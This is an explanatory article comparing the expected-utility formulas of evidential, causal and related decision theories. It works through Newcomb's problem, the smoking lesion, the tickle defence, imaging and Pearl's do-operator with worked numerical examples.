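# Expected-utility formulas of causal, evidential, timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, and how to read their differences

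## The formula all five theories share and the three places where they differ

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Most formal theories start from the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option.

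Much of the disagreement in the field is about how to interpret the phrase "if the agent takes the option". Philosophers worked out the two older answers, evidential and causal decision theory, between the 1960s and the 1980s. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are more recent and come mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Nate Soares. All five theories recommend the same option in most everyday choices. Their recommendations differ in unusual problems, typically ones where somebody has predicted what the agent will do.

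### Why the probabilities must depend on the option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he would do better not to study.

It is easier to find the mistake with numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz sets the case as an exercise early in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and returns to it in the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* with these utilities:

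| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

To score a row, the student calculates an expectation by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of a share that will sell for $100 after a good earnings report and $10 after a bad one. If the buyer is 40% confident of a good report, the expectation is 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $10 = $46. This is the average the buyer would get over many such purchases, though no single share will sell for $46.

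Now suppose the student puts his chance of passing at 0.55 and uses that figure in both rows. Studying scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05, and not studying scores 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85. For any fixed probability p of passing, not studying scores higher by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4.

What has gone wrong is that he used the same probability twice, although studying makes passing more likely. Imagine 100 students like him. Fifty study, and 45 of those pass; fifty don't, and 10 of those pass. The overall pass rate is 55%, but it describes neither group. The figure he needs for each row is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

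```
P(pass | study) = P(study and pass) / P(study) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9
```

Conditioning keeps only the cases where the student studies and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. It works only if the event after the bar has a probability above zero. The same calculation gives P(pass | don't study) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. With these figures, which are also Schwarz's, studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

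Fixed probabilities are appropriate when the states of the world in the table are independent of the options. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use them, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. According to *Decision Theory*, Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory on fixed probabilities and required this independence. Richard Jeffrey removed the requirement in 1965 by replacing the fixed probabilities with conditional ones.

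This does not settle the matter, because "independent" and "depend" are ambiguous. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three senses. Passing is logically independent of studying if all four combinations of the two are possible, which they are. It is probabilistically independent if learning that the student studied would not change the probability of passing. It is causally independent if studying has no influence on passing. In the exam case, passing depends on studying in both the probabilistic and the causal sense, so the case does not require a choice between those two senses.

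Other cases force a choice between evidence and influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both biases equally likely. The probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 before any toss, and 0.82 given heads on the first. The first toss has no effect on the second; it is only evidence about the coin's bias. If an option were related to an outcome in the same way, should that count in the option's favour? The exam example can't answer this, because there the evidence and the influence favour the same option.

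### The general formula

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave a formula that leaves the meaning of "depend" open, so that each theory can supply its own:

```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(a ↪ o ; x) · U(o)
         o
```

Here a is one of the actions open to the agent, x is what the agent has observed so far, and o is a possible outcome with utility U(o). P is the agent's probability distribution over everything it is unsure about, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". P(a ↪ o ; x) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent does a after observing x.

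The hooked arrow is the open slot in the formula. The formula goes back to *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978), which proposed that a person weighing a decision should consider statements of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". Their rule, which Gallow writes out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, is to multiply the probability of each such statement by the value of the outcome and add the results. The corresponding symbol had one definite meaning for Gibbard and Harper, but Yudkowsky and Soares kept the shape of the sum and let the arrow stand for any way of building the hypothetical case. Other authors mark the same slot differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts a subscript on the P and reads it as "on the supposition that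 the agent chooses" the act. "Supposition" is a good general word for whatever operation fills the slot.

To apply the formula, the agent starts with a model of the world. For each option, it makes a copy of the model and modifies it to show how things would stand if it took that option. It then computes the average utility in each copy and takes the option with the highest average. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these copies to notes on scratch paper, because the agent uses them to choose but need not believe any of them.

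The last step has its own symbol, argmax:

```
argmax  EU(a)
 a ∈ A
```

"Argmax" means the option, among those listed beneath the word, that makes the expression after it largest. A is the set of available actions, and a ∈ A means that a is one of them. Argmax gives the option rather than its score, so for the student it is "study", which has the largest expected utility, 0.1.

Let the variables ACT, OBS and OUTCOME stand for what the agent does, what it has observed and what results, with values a, x and o. Let V be the utility of OUTCOME. Then E(V | …) is the average of V, weighted by the probabilities that hold under the expression after the bar, and the theories differ in that expression.

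Utilities must also reflect how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which option is better.

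Everything below treats utility as linear in dollars, with each dollar worth one unit, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. This is a simplification, but it doesn't affect the problems that divide the five theories. Money is usually a poor stand-in for utility because an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many. Titelbaum imagines a person stranded at night without the $1 bus fare, who sensibly prefers a sure dollar to a coin flip for $2.02.

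### Joyce's claim that the theories share one account of value

The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, gave a reason to think that fitting rival theories into one formula is more than a trick of notation. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) argued that Jeffrey's evidential theory has the right account of valuing and is wrong only about the "epistemic standpoint" from which an agent should evaluate its acts. In other words, the dispute is about what an agent should believe while supposing that it takes an option, and once that is settled, everyone computes the option's worth in the same way.

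Joyce backed this with a representation theorem. Such theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, probabilities and utilities exist for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Joyce's version is general enough to yield either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. Joyce had mainly those two in mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theorem also covers functional decision theory, because functional decision theory too only adds constraints on what would happen under each option.

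If that is right, two people who disagree about one of these problems can still agree on how much a million dollars is worth and on averaging. It also means that the theorem can't determine who is correct, because it leaves the standpoint as a free parameter. Joyce prefers the causal side because of a separate view about what deciding is. In a passage Gallow quotes, he says that to evaluate an act is to ask "what would happen were it to be done", a claim an evidential theorist can reject while accepting the whole theorem.

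### Three questions to put to any formula

Issa Rice, who posts on the forum LessWrong as riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, noticed that a reader can tell most of the theories apart by looking at three places in their formulas. All of them have roughly this shape:

```
argmax   E(V | the observation or nothing, a supposition)
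options
```

So the questions are:

1. What stands beneath argmax, actions or policies?
2. Does OBS = x appear as a condition?
3. What does the agent suppose, and by which operation?

A policy, usually written π, is a rule that assigns an action π(x) to every possible observation x. Suppose the student will hear whether the exam is open-book or closed-book before he decides whether to study. He has two actions but four policies: always study, never study, study only if it is closed-book, and study only if it is open-book. A formula with π beneath argmax selects a whole policy, and the agent then takes the action that policy assigns to what it actually observes.

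The second question is whether the formula conditions on that observation. Say the student hears "closed-book". A formula with OBS = closed-book after the bar is updateful, meaning that it excludes every case in which the exam is open-book before scoring anything. An updateless formula leaves the condition out and uses the prior, the distribution P from before the news. The open-book cases then still count towards the score, even though the student knows he is not in one of them. He can still act on the news, since the best policy may well assign different actions to the two announcements. riceissa points out that the difference can matter only in problems with something to observe, and warns that people also use "updateless" in other senses.

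An example from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates the third question. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she conditions on taking the $1, written ACT = a after the bar, she considers only cases where she takes it, and in those she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If she instead intervenes, written do(ACT = a), she sets her action to "take the $1" and changes only what follows from it. No stranger appears, and she is $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100.

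The newer theories use logical supposition, in which the agent supposes that the computation producing her choice returns a given output. Whatever depends on that output changes with it, which can include a prediction that someone else made by working through the same computation. So the third question has two parts: whether the agent supposes an act or an output, and how she works out what follows from it. In a comment on riceissa's post, Abram Demski recommends keeping the two parts separate. He also cautions that the familiar labels refer to clusters of views rather than finished formal theories. There are several ways to formalise causal supposition, and there is no accepted account of logical supposition.

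Some differences between the theories do not appear in their formulas. One is whether an agent following the theory would want to bind itself in advance, or rewrite itself to follow a different theory. Rice guesses that this follows from the answers to the three questions.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. This version is from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice and left. She put the million in box B if she predicted the agent would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this.

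| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here, 99% accuracy means that, given either choice, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. So P(full | only B) = 0.99 and P(full | both) = 0.01. Some authors instead define accuracy as the probability of the choice given the prediction. The two definitions can give different numbers unless both predictions were equally likely to begin with.

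In this table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, just as not studying was better in each column of the student's table. The student's argument failed because passing depended on studying. Whether the contents of box B depend on the agent's choice is a harder question. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, evidential and causal theorists accuse each other of making a mistake like the student's.

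## How evidential decision theory conditions on the act

For an evidential decision theorist, the contents of box B depend on the agent's choice if learning of the choice would change the probability that the box is full. Whether the choice has any influence on the box is irrelevant. Richard Jeffrey built this idea into the formula of his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*:

```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(s | a) · U(a & s)
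         s
```

In this formula, s is a possible state of the world, and U(a & s) is the utility of doing a in that state. The student's second calculation used this formula. In Savage's theory, only states have probabilities. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Jeffrey treated acts, states and consequences all as propositions, so an act can also have a probability and be evidence about a state.

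Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory in a more modern form:

```
EDT(P, x) =  argmax  E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
              a ∈ A
```

The agent's only model of the world is the distribution P, with no graph of what causes what. She scores each action by conditioning on it and on what she has observed, in either order, and chooses the action with the highest score. Her own act therefore enters the formula as evidence, just as a weather report would. In the diagrams of *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), an option is an observation that the modeller attaches to the agent's choice. A common gloss is that the theory ranks acts by their news value, so the best act is the one she would be happiest to learn she had performed.

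### Why the division into states does not matter

Jeffrey's formula includes states, unlike the modern one, but both give the same answer. An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* helps to show why. A guest is choosing between party A and party B and would rather avoid Bob, who wants to be wherever the guest is. There is a 50% chance that Bob finds out where the guest is going and follows. Otherwise he picks a party at random.

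| | Bob at A | Bob at B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 5 |
| Go to B | 3 | 0 |

The states are Bob's possible locations. If the guest goes to A, Bob is there with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so going to A has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Going to B has an expected utility of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.75.

We can also divide the possibilities by what Bob knows. He finds out (0.5), or he doesn't and picks A (0.25), or he doesn't and picks B (0.25). Going to A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and going to B scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, the same as before. Fixed probabilities give these scores under this division, but dividing by Bob's location and assigning a fixed probability of 0.5 to each would give 3 and 1.5.

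The scores agree because P(o | a) is the total probability, given a, of all the states in which a leads to outcome o. Dividing the states more finely or coarsely doesn't change the score, as long as each state together with the act determines everything the agent cares about. One can use the outcomes themselves as the states, which gives the modern formula. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, counts this freedom in choosing states as a merit of the evidential approach, since many causal theories work only if the states are set up correctly beforehand.

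The same algebra supports an argument for the theory. Jeffrey's formula is also his general rule for how desirable any proposition is, so an act's expected utility is the desirability of the proposition that the agent performs it. Causal theorists therefore have to hold that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. They accept this, and reply that the point of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, which is different from receiving good news.

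### Newcomb's problem

With the 99% predictor, the formula gives:

```
E(V | only box B)  =  0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0      =  $990,000
E(V | both boxes)  =  0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  =   $11,000
```

So the theory recommends taking only box B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure. This is an arithmetical slip, and they give the same sum correctly when they come to functional decision theory.)

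The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, taking only box B scores higher whenever r is above 0.5005. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, conclude that problems with this structure are fairly common, because spouses, employers and parents predict other people somewhat better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees that a good enough predictor is feasible with present technology, but thinks that picturing such a predictor concretely makes it obvious that the agent should take both boxes.

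### The smoking lesion

Fewer people are willing to follow the formula in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Brian Skyrms (1980). In an imaginary world, a lesion causes cancer and makes people want to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies promoted a similar story about the real world in the 1950s, with a gene in place of the lesion.

Suppose that smoking has a utility of 1,000 for the agent, that cancer has a utility of −1,000,000, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion, but she assigns P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8 and P(lesion | refrain) = 0.2.

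```
E(V | smoke)    =  1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000,000  =  −799,000
E(V | refrain)  =      0 − 0.2 × 1,000,000  =  −200,000
```

The formula favours refraining, as it would whenever the two probabilities differed by more than 0.001. This seems wrong, because she either has the lesion or doesn't, and by refraining she gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad evidence. Causal decision theory recommends smoking.

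An evidential theorist can't easily treat this case differently from Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with observing that renaming the variables turns either problem into the other, so that the lesion replaces a disposition to take both boxes and cancer replaces the empty box. Since the evidential formula uses only P, matching probabilities must produce matching advice. Anyone who wants to defend both the theory and the choice to smoke has to argue that the probabilities were wrong.

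### The tickle defence

According to the tickle defence, the calculation wrongly left the agent's desire to smoke out of x. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and an agent deciding whether to smoke can presumably tell whether she wants to. That feeling, the "tickle", is an observation, so it belongs after the conditioning bar.

Here is a population of 160 people that fits the probabilities above:

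| | Feels the desire | Doesn't feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 70 people, 63 with the lesion | 10 people, 1 with the lesion |
| Refrains | 10 people, 9 with the lesion | 70 people, 7 with the lesion |

Of the 80 smokers, 64 have the lesion, which is 0.8, and of the 80 who refrain, 16 have it, which is 0.2. But among those who feel the desire the figure is 0.9 whether they smoke or not, and among those who don't it is 0.1 either way. An agent who notices the desire should therefore use 0.9 in both rows. Smoking then scores −899,000 and refraining −900,000. If smoking is worth the same 1,000 to someone without the desire, the scores are −99,000 and −100,000. In general, the defence is the claim that

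```
P(lesion | OBS = x, smoke)  =  P(lesion | OBS = x, refrain)
```

once x includes the desire. The desire is bad news, but acting on it adds no more.

Statisticians say that the desire "screens off" the act from the lesion. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that conditioning on the tickle has the same effect here as conditioning on the hidden cause. Vassend, who defends causal decision theory, sees this as a way for sophisticated evidential theorists to imitate causal reasoning without mentioning causes.

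Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent who feels nothing in particular always has a substitute for the feeling, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which people now call a metatickle. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Khan sets out the argument in symbols, where T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C is the common cause, and s is the state she cares about.

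1. Given T, the cause makes no further difference to the act: P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C).
2. Independence runs both ways, so given T the act is no evidence about the cause: P(C | T, a) = P(C | T, not a).
3. The act was evidence about the state only through the cause, so P(s | T, a) = P(s | T).

The first step could fail if the cause affected something other than beliefs and desires, such as the agent's decision rule. Eells answered that the agent believes any such influence is insignificant.

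If the argument works, it also applies to Newcomb's problem, where something in the agent's mind presumably leads both to her choice and to the prediction. Once she knows T, she should assign the same probability q to box B being full, whatever she does. Taking only box B is then worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The defence answers the objection about smoking, but evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes and no longer values taking only box B at $990,000.

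Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem blocks this second result. Under it, nothing the agent knows, including which way she is leaning, changes the probability that the prediction is correct given her choice. No tickle can then change that probability, so the original calculation still applies.

#### Deliberation and self-knowledge

Eells was vague about how an agent whose beliefs change as she deliberates comes to know T. Skyrms tried to model the process with an agent whose probability of taking both boxes rises while that act has the higher evidential value and falls while it has the lower. With the usual payoffs, taking only box B has the higher evidential value whenever P(full | only B) exceeds P(full | both) by more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

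An undecided agent starts with a wide gap, so she moves towards taking only box B. As she approaches certainty, the gap falls to 0.001, where the two acts are equally good, so she stops just short of certainty. She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she started close to it. So self-knowledge of this kind doesn't reliably lead to the causal answer.

Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop deliberating just because the two acts have equal expected utility. As long as her act is evidence about the box, further reflection may tell her more. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking throughout deliberation, whichever act she currently favours. She may at first become more inclined to take one box, but once the gap is below 0.001 she becomes more inclined to take both, and she ends up certain that she will.

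The assumption that the gap closes is the weak point. David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he wanted a decision theory to serve other people too. Someone may be moved by things other than her beliefs and desires, or may not know how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that an agent needs access to her beliefs and desires to apply either. But he concedes that the gap can stay open if the agent believes that the predictor understands her decision-making better than she does, which seems a fairly natural belief about a predictor that is 99% accurate.

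Khan also found that Huttegger's model does not reconcile evidential and causal decision theory in every case. In Death in Damascus, where an agent tries to avoid Death, who has predicted where she will go, the result depends on exactly how the gap closes.

Eells separately objected that the smoking problem is contrived because it asks people to choose without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so the correlation that deters these agents would not exist. They recommend abandoning the problem, but still reject evidential decision theory, mainly because of cases such as XOR blackmail, a later problem in which perfect self-knowledge doesn't help.

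### Acts with probability zero

Conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability. If the agent is certain that she won't perform an act, that probability is zero and the formula leaves the act's value undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the rule that she doesn't consider such acts.

Wolfgang Spohn objected in 1977 that conditioning on the act makes the agent's choice depend too heavily on her prior. Suppose she can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she is certain that she will take the $1, she can't condition on taking the $100, so she takes the $1. For any available act, a suitably extreme prior will make an evidential agent choose it, whatever else she knows.

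The usual defence is that nobody should be that certain. A stray cosmic ray could always hit her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a problem in which a cosmic ray can do just that, and in which anyone it affects has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Then nearly all the cases in which she takes the $100 are cases in which a ray has hit her, and the formula gives roughly:

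```
E(V | take $100)  ≈  100 − 1,000  =  −900
E(V | take $1)    ≈  1
```

So she takes the $1. If she had started out almost certain of taking the $100, the expected utilities would be about 100 for taking the $100 and −999 for taking the $1, and she would have taken the $100. With either prior, she does what she expected to do, even though both acts have nonzero probability.

The formula takes P as given, so it does not rule out the first prior, though an evidential theorist can say that this prior is unreasonable and may be right. Huttegger mentions a longer-running debate over whether a deliberating agent can meaningfully assign probabilities to her own acts.

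Zero probabilities are also a problem for the tickle defence. The better an agent knows her beliefs, desires and decision rule, the better she can predict what she will do, and the closer the probabilities of the alternatives get to zero. Huttegger's agent ends up certain of taking both boxes. P(full | only B) is then undefined, so Huttegger has to assign it a value by continuity from nearby cases. Yudkowsky and Soares see Eells's defence as, in effect, pushing the probability of taking only box B to zero so that the agent can't consider it.

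### Two extensions to sequences of choices

Everitt and colleagues require every act to have some positive probability, and then consider an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. To plan ahead she has to predict her next observation e, and there are two natural things for her to condition on:

```
next action:   P(e | history, a)
whole policy:  P(e | history, a, the later actions that π prescribes)
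```

In both versions, the value of a policy is the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of what follows. The versions are identical when there is only one choice.

The next-action rule and the whole-policy rule give different values if the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside box B before choosing. Suppose the box is full or empty with equal prior probability, and the agent's policy is to look and then take only box B whatever it contains. Under the next-action rule, this policy is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, because looking is no evidence about the contents. Under the whole-policy rule, it is worth $990,000, because the later choice already counts as evidence that the box is full.

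Neither kind of agent adopts this plan, because Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to carry out later. Once an agent has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Both agents foresee this, so they take box B without looking, for $990,000. They would even pay to avoid being shown the contents, a consequence that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* attributes to Skyrms and that many people find hard to accept.

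In another example, the two versions disagree about whether to see a doctor. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats and later makes them ill. The doctor can cure it, but treatment lowers utility by 4, whereas the illness lowers it by 10. Healthy agents who don't see the doctor always meet a kitten, but infected ones meet one only 20% of the time. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to utility, but both versions recommend against it, as in the smoking case.

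Among 100 agents who don't go to the doctor, 50 are infected and 50 are healthy. Of the infected agents, 40 meet no kitten and 10 meet one, and 2 of those 10 leave it alone. All 50 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 40 leave it alone. The next-action agent starts from all 100: 40% meet no kitten and are infected, and of the 42 who meet one and leave it alone, 2 are infected. Staying away from the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10), or about −4.3. That is worse than the −4 for going, so she goes.

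The whole-policy agent counts only agents whose later actions also fit her plan. In this model everyone has to act twice, so agents who meet no kitten still make an idle choice between "yes" and "no" with even odds, and 20 of the 40 fit. That leaves 62 agents, 22 of them ill. Staying away is worth about −3.5, so she doesn't go.

This disagreement depends on the idle choice. Without it, all 40 would fit the plan, 42 of 82 would be ill, and staying away would be worth about −5.1, so both agents would see the doctor. The two rules would still differ, as the Newcomb figures show, but the agents' choices in the kitten example would no longer show it.

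Everitt and colleagues also prove that causal decision theory has only one extension of this kind. A causal agent doesn't treat her own future acts as evidence, so adding them to the supposition doesn't change her predictions about what she will observe next.

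## How causal decision theory intervenes on the act

Causal decision theorists score an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, and ignore what the act merely reveals about things it can't affect. This takes a different kind of supposition from conditioning. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with an example. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. But if Germany had had nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them, and Germany might have won the war.

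The "did have" version is an indicative supposition, which is expressed in probability by conditioning. The "had had" version is a subjunctive supposition, in which we imagine a world that matches ours up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough to make the supposition true, and then develops according to the usual laws. Causal theorists agree that decisions call for subjunctive supposition, but they have several formulas for it.

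### The probability of a conditional

Robert Stalnaker suggested the oldest of these formulas in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it:

```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(a □→ o) · U(o)
         o
```

The expression a □→ o means "if a were done, o would result", and P(a □→ o) is the probability that this sentence is true. On Stalnaker's account, it is true if o holds in the world that, among those where the agent does a, is most like the actual one. For example, suppose a box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on an earlier coin toss. "If I took the box, I would get a million" is true just when the box is full, so its probability is 0.5.

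English sentences of this kind often have two readings. Gallow imagines a perfect predictor and someone who took both boxes and left with $1,000. We could tell him, "If you had taken only box B, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have a million." We could also tell him, "If you had taken only box B, it would still have been empty, and you would have nothing." In the first, we reason backwards from the act to its causes, which philosophers call backtracking. Causal theorists need the second reading, in which we hold fixed everything except the choice and its effects.

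"Influences" has a narrower meaning here than "causes". In an example that Gallow takes from Brian Hedden, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you threw your own rock, it would knock the other one aside and break the window, so your throw would cause the breakage. But the window will break whether or not you throw, so you have no influence over whether it breaks, and throwing would only waste effort. A causal theorist therefore advises you not to throw.

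The formula also assumes there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But perhaps there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. In that case, Gallow points out, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, and both have probability zero. The formula then clearly misvalues the bet, scoring it 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0, the same as declining it.

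### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis avoided this problem in 1981 by moving the causal information into the states:

```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(K) · U(a & K)
         K
```

K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. U(a & K) is the expected utility of doing a if K is true. A dependency hypothesis can include chances, so the agent in the coin example can be certain of "if I took the bet, heads would have a chance of one half". Taking the bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.50, so she declines it.

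With the same states, Jeffrey's evidential formula would use P(K | a) instead of P(K). The agent can't influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so Lewis weights each one by its unconditional probability, P(K). Evidence that the act provides about K therefore doesn't affect the act's score.

Brian Skyrms had already published a close relative of this formula. His K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and c ranges over the things she may influence:

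```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(K)  Σ  P(c | K & a) · U(c & K & a)
         K        c
```

The inner sum is the expected utility of the act given one set of outside factors, and the outer sum averages over those sets. Skyrms still conditions on the act, but only after fixing everything outside the agent's influence. He wanted to avoid relying on counterfactual sentences because he thought they were too ambiguous. Armendt (1986) says in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis's theory is formally equivalent to Skyrms's once one fills in the details.

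Someone using either formula must choose the states carefully. Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong. Suppose we divide the possibilities into "the prediction is right", with probability 0.99, and "the prediction is wrong", with probability 0.01:

| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

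Using these fixed probabilities in both rows gives $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both, which are the evidential values. This is a mistake because the agent influences whether the prediction is right. If the predictor has predicted that she will take only box B, taking both would make the prediction wrong. "Full" and "empty" are suitable states because she has no influence over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later versions, by Howard Sobel, Joyce and Paul Weirich, that give the same score under more than one division into states.

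### Imaging

Lewis's formula requires a definite fact about what the chances would be if the agent acted differently, and Joyce doubted that there always is one. He asked, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, what the chance would be that she would grow up to be a dentist. He thought the question had no answer.

Sobel and Joyce use an operation called imaging, which does not depend on such facts. To image her probabilities on an act a, the agent starts with her probability for each possible world. She leaves it where it is if she does a in that world. Otherwise she moves it to the most similar world in which she does a, or divides it among several such worlds. If Pᵃ is the resulting distribution, then

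```
EU(a) =  Σ  Pᵃ(w) · U(w)
         w
```

where w ranges over possible worlds. An agent facing the 99% predictor, who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, would get these probabilities:

| World | Before supposing | Conditioned on only B | Imaged on only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B, box full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Only B, box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both, box full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
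| Both, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking only box B raises the probability that the box is full to 0.99. Imaging on the same act moves the 0.495 from "both, box empty" to "only B, box empty", because the most similar world in which she takes only box B has the same contents. It likewise moves the 0.005 from "both, box full" to "only B, box full". The probability that the box is full stays at 0.5, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking only box B and $501,000 for taking both.

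### Pearl's do operation

Yudkowsky and Soares use a formulation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, because it is among the easiest to make precise:

```
CDT(P, G, x) =  argmax  E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
                 a ∈ A
```

Besides the distribution P, the agent now needs a graph G, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Since the observation comes before the act, it makes no difference whether she conditions on it before or after intervening. Newcomb's problem has no relevant observation, and its graph contains these arrows:

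```
PREDISPOSITION  →  ACT         →  OUTCOME  →  V
PREDISPOSITION  →  PREDICTION  →  BOX B    →  OUTCOME
ACCURATE        →  PREDICTION
```

PREDISPOSITION is the agent's tendency to take one box or both, which influences both her act and the prediction. ACCURATE records whether the predictor reads this tendency correctly. To evaluate taking only box B, the agent performs do(ACT = only B) as follows:

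1. She cuts the arrow from PREDISPOSITION to ACT and sets ACT to "only B". Her tendency no longer determines her act in the model.
2. She follows the arrows leading out of ACT and recomputes what she finds. OUTCOME becomes $1,000,000 if the box is full and $0 if it is empty, and V changes with it.
3. She leaves every other variable alone. PREDISPOSITION, ACCURATE, PREDICTION and BOX B keep the probabilities they had before.

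The same operation in symbols starts from the fact that the probability of a complete assignment of values is a product, with one factor for each variable given the variables that point to it. Leaving out the variables further down the graph, and averaging over ACCURATE, we have:

```
before:          P(predisposition) · P(act | predisposition) · P(prediction | predisposition)
after do(act):   P(predisposition) · P(prediction | predisposition)
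```

Intervening deletes the factor for the act and keeps the others. Conditioning keeps that factor too, so learning the act changes the probability of each predisposition and, through it, of each prediction.

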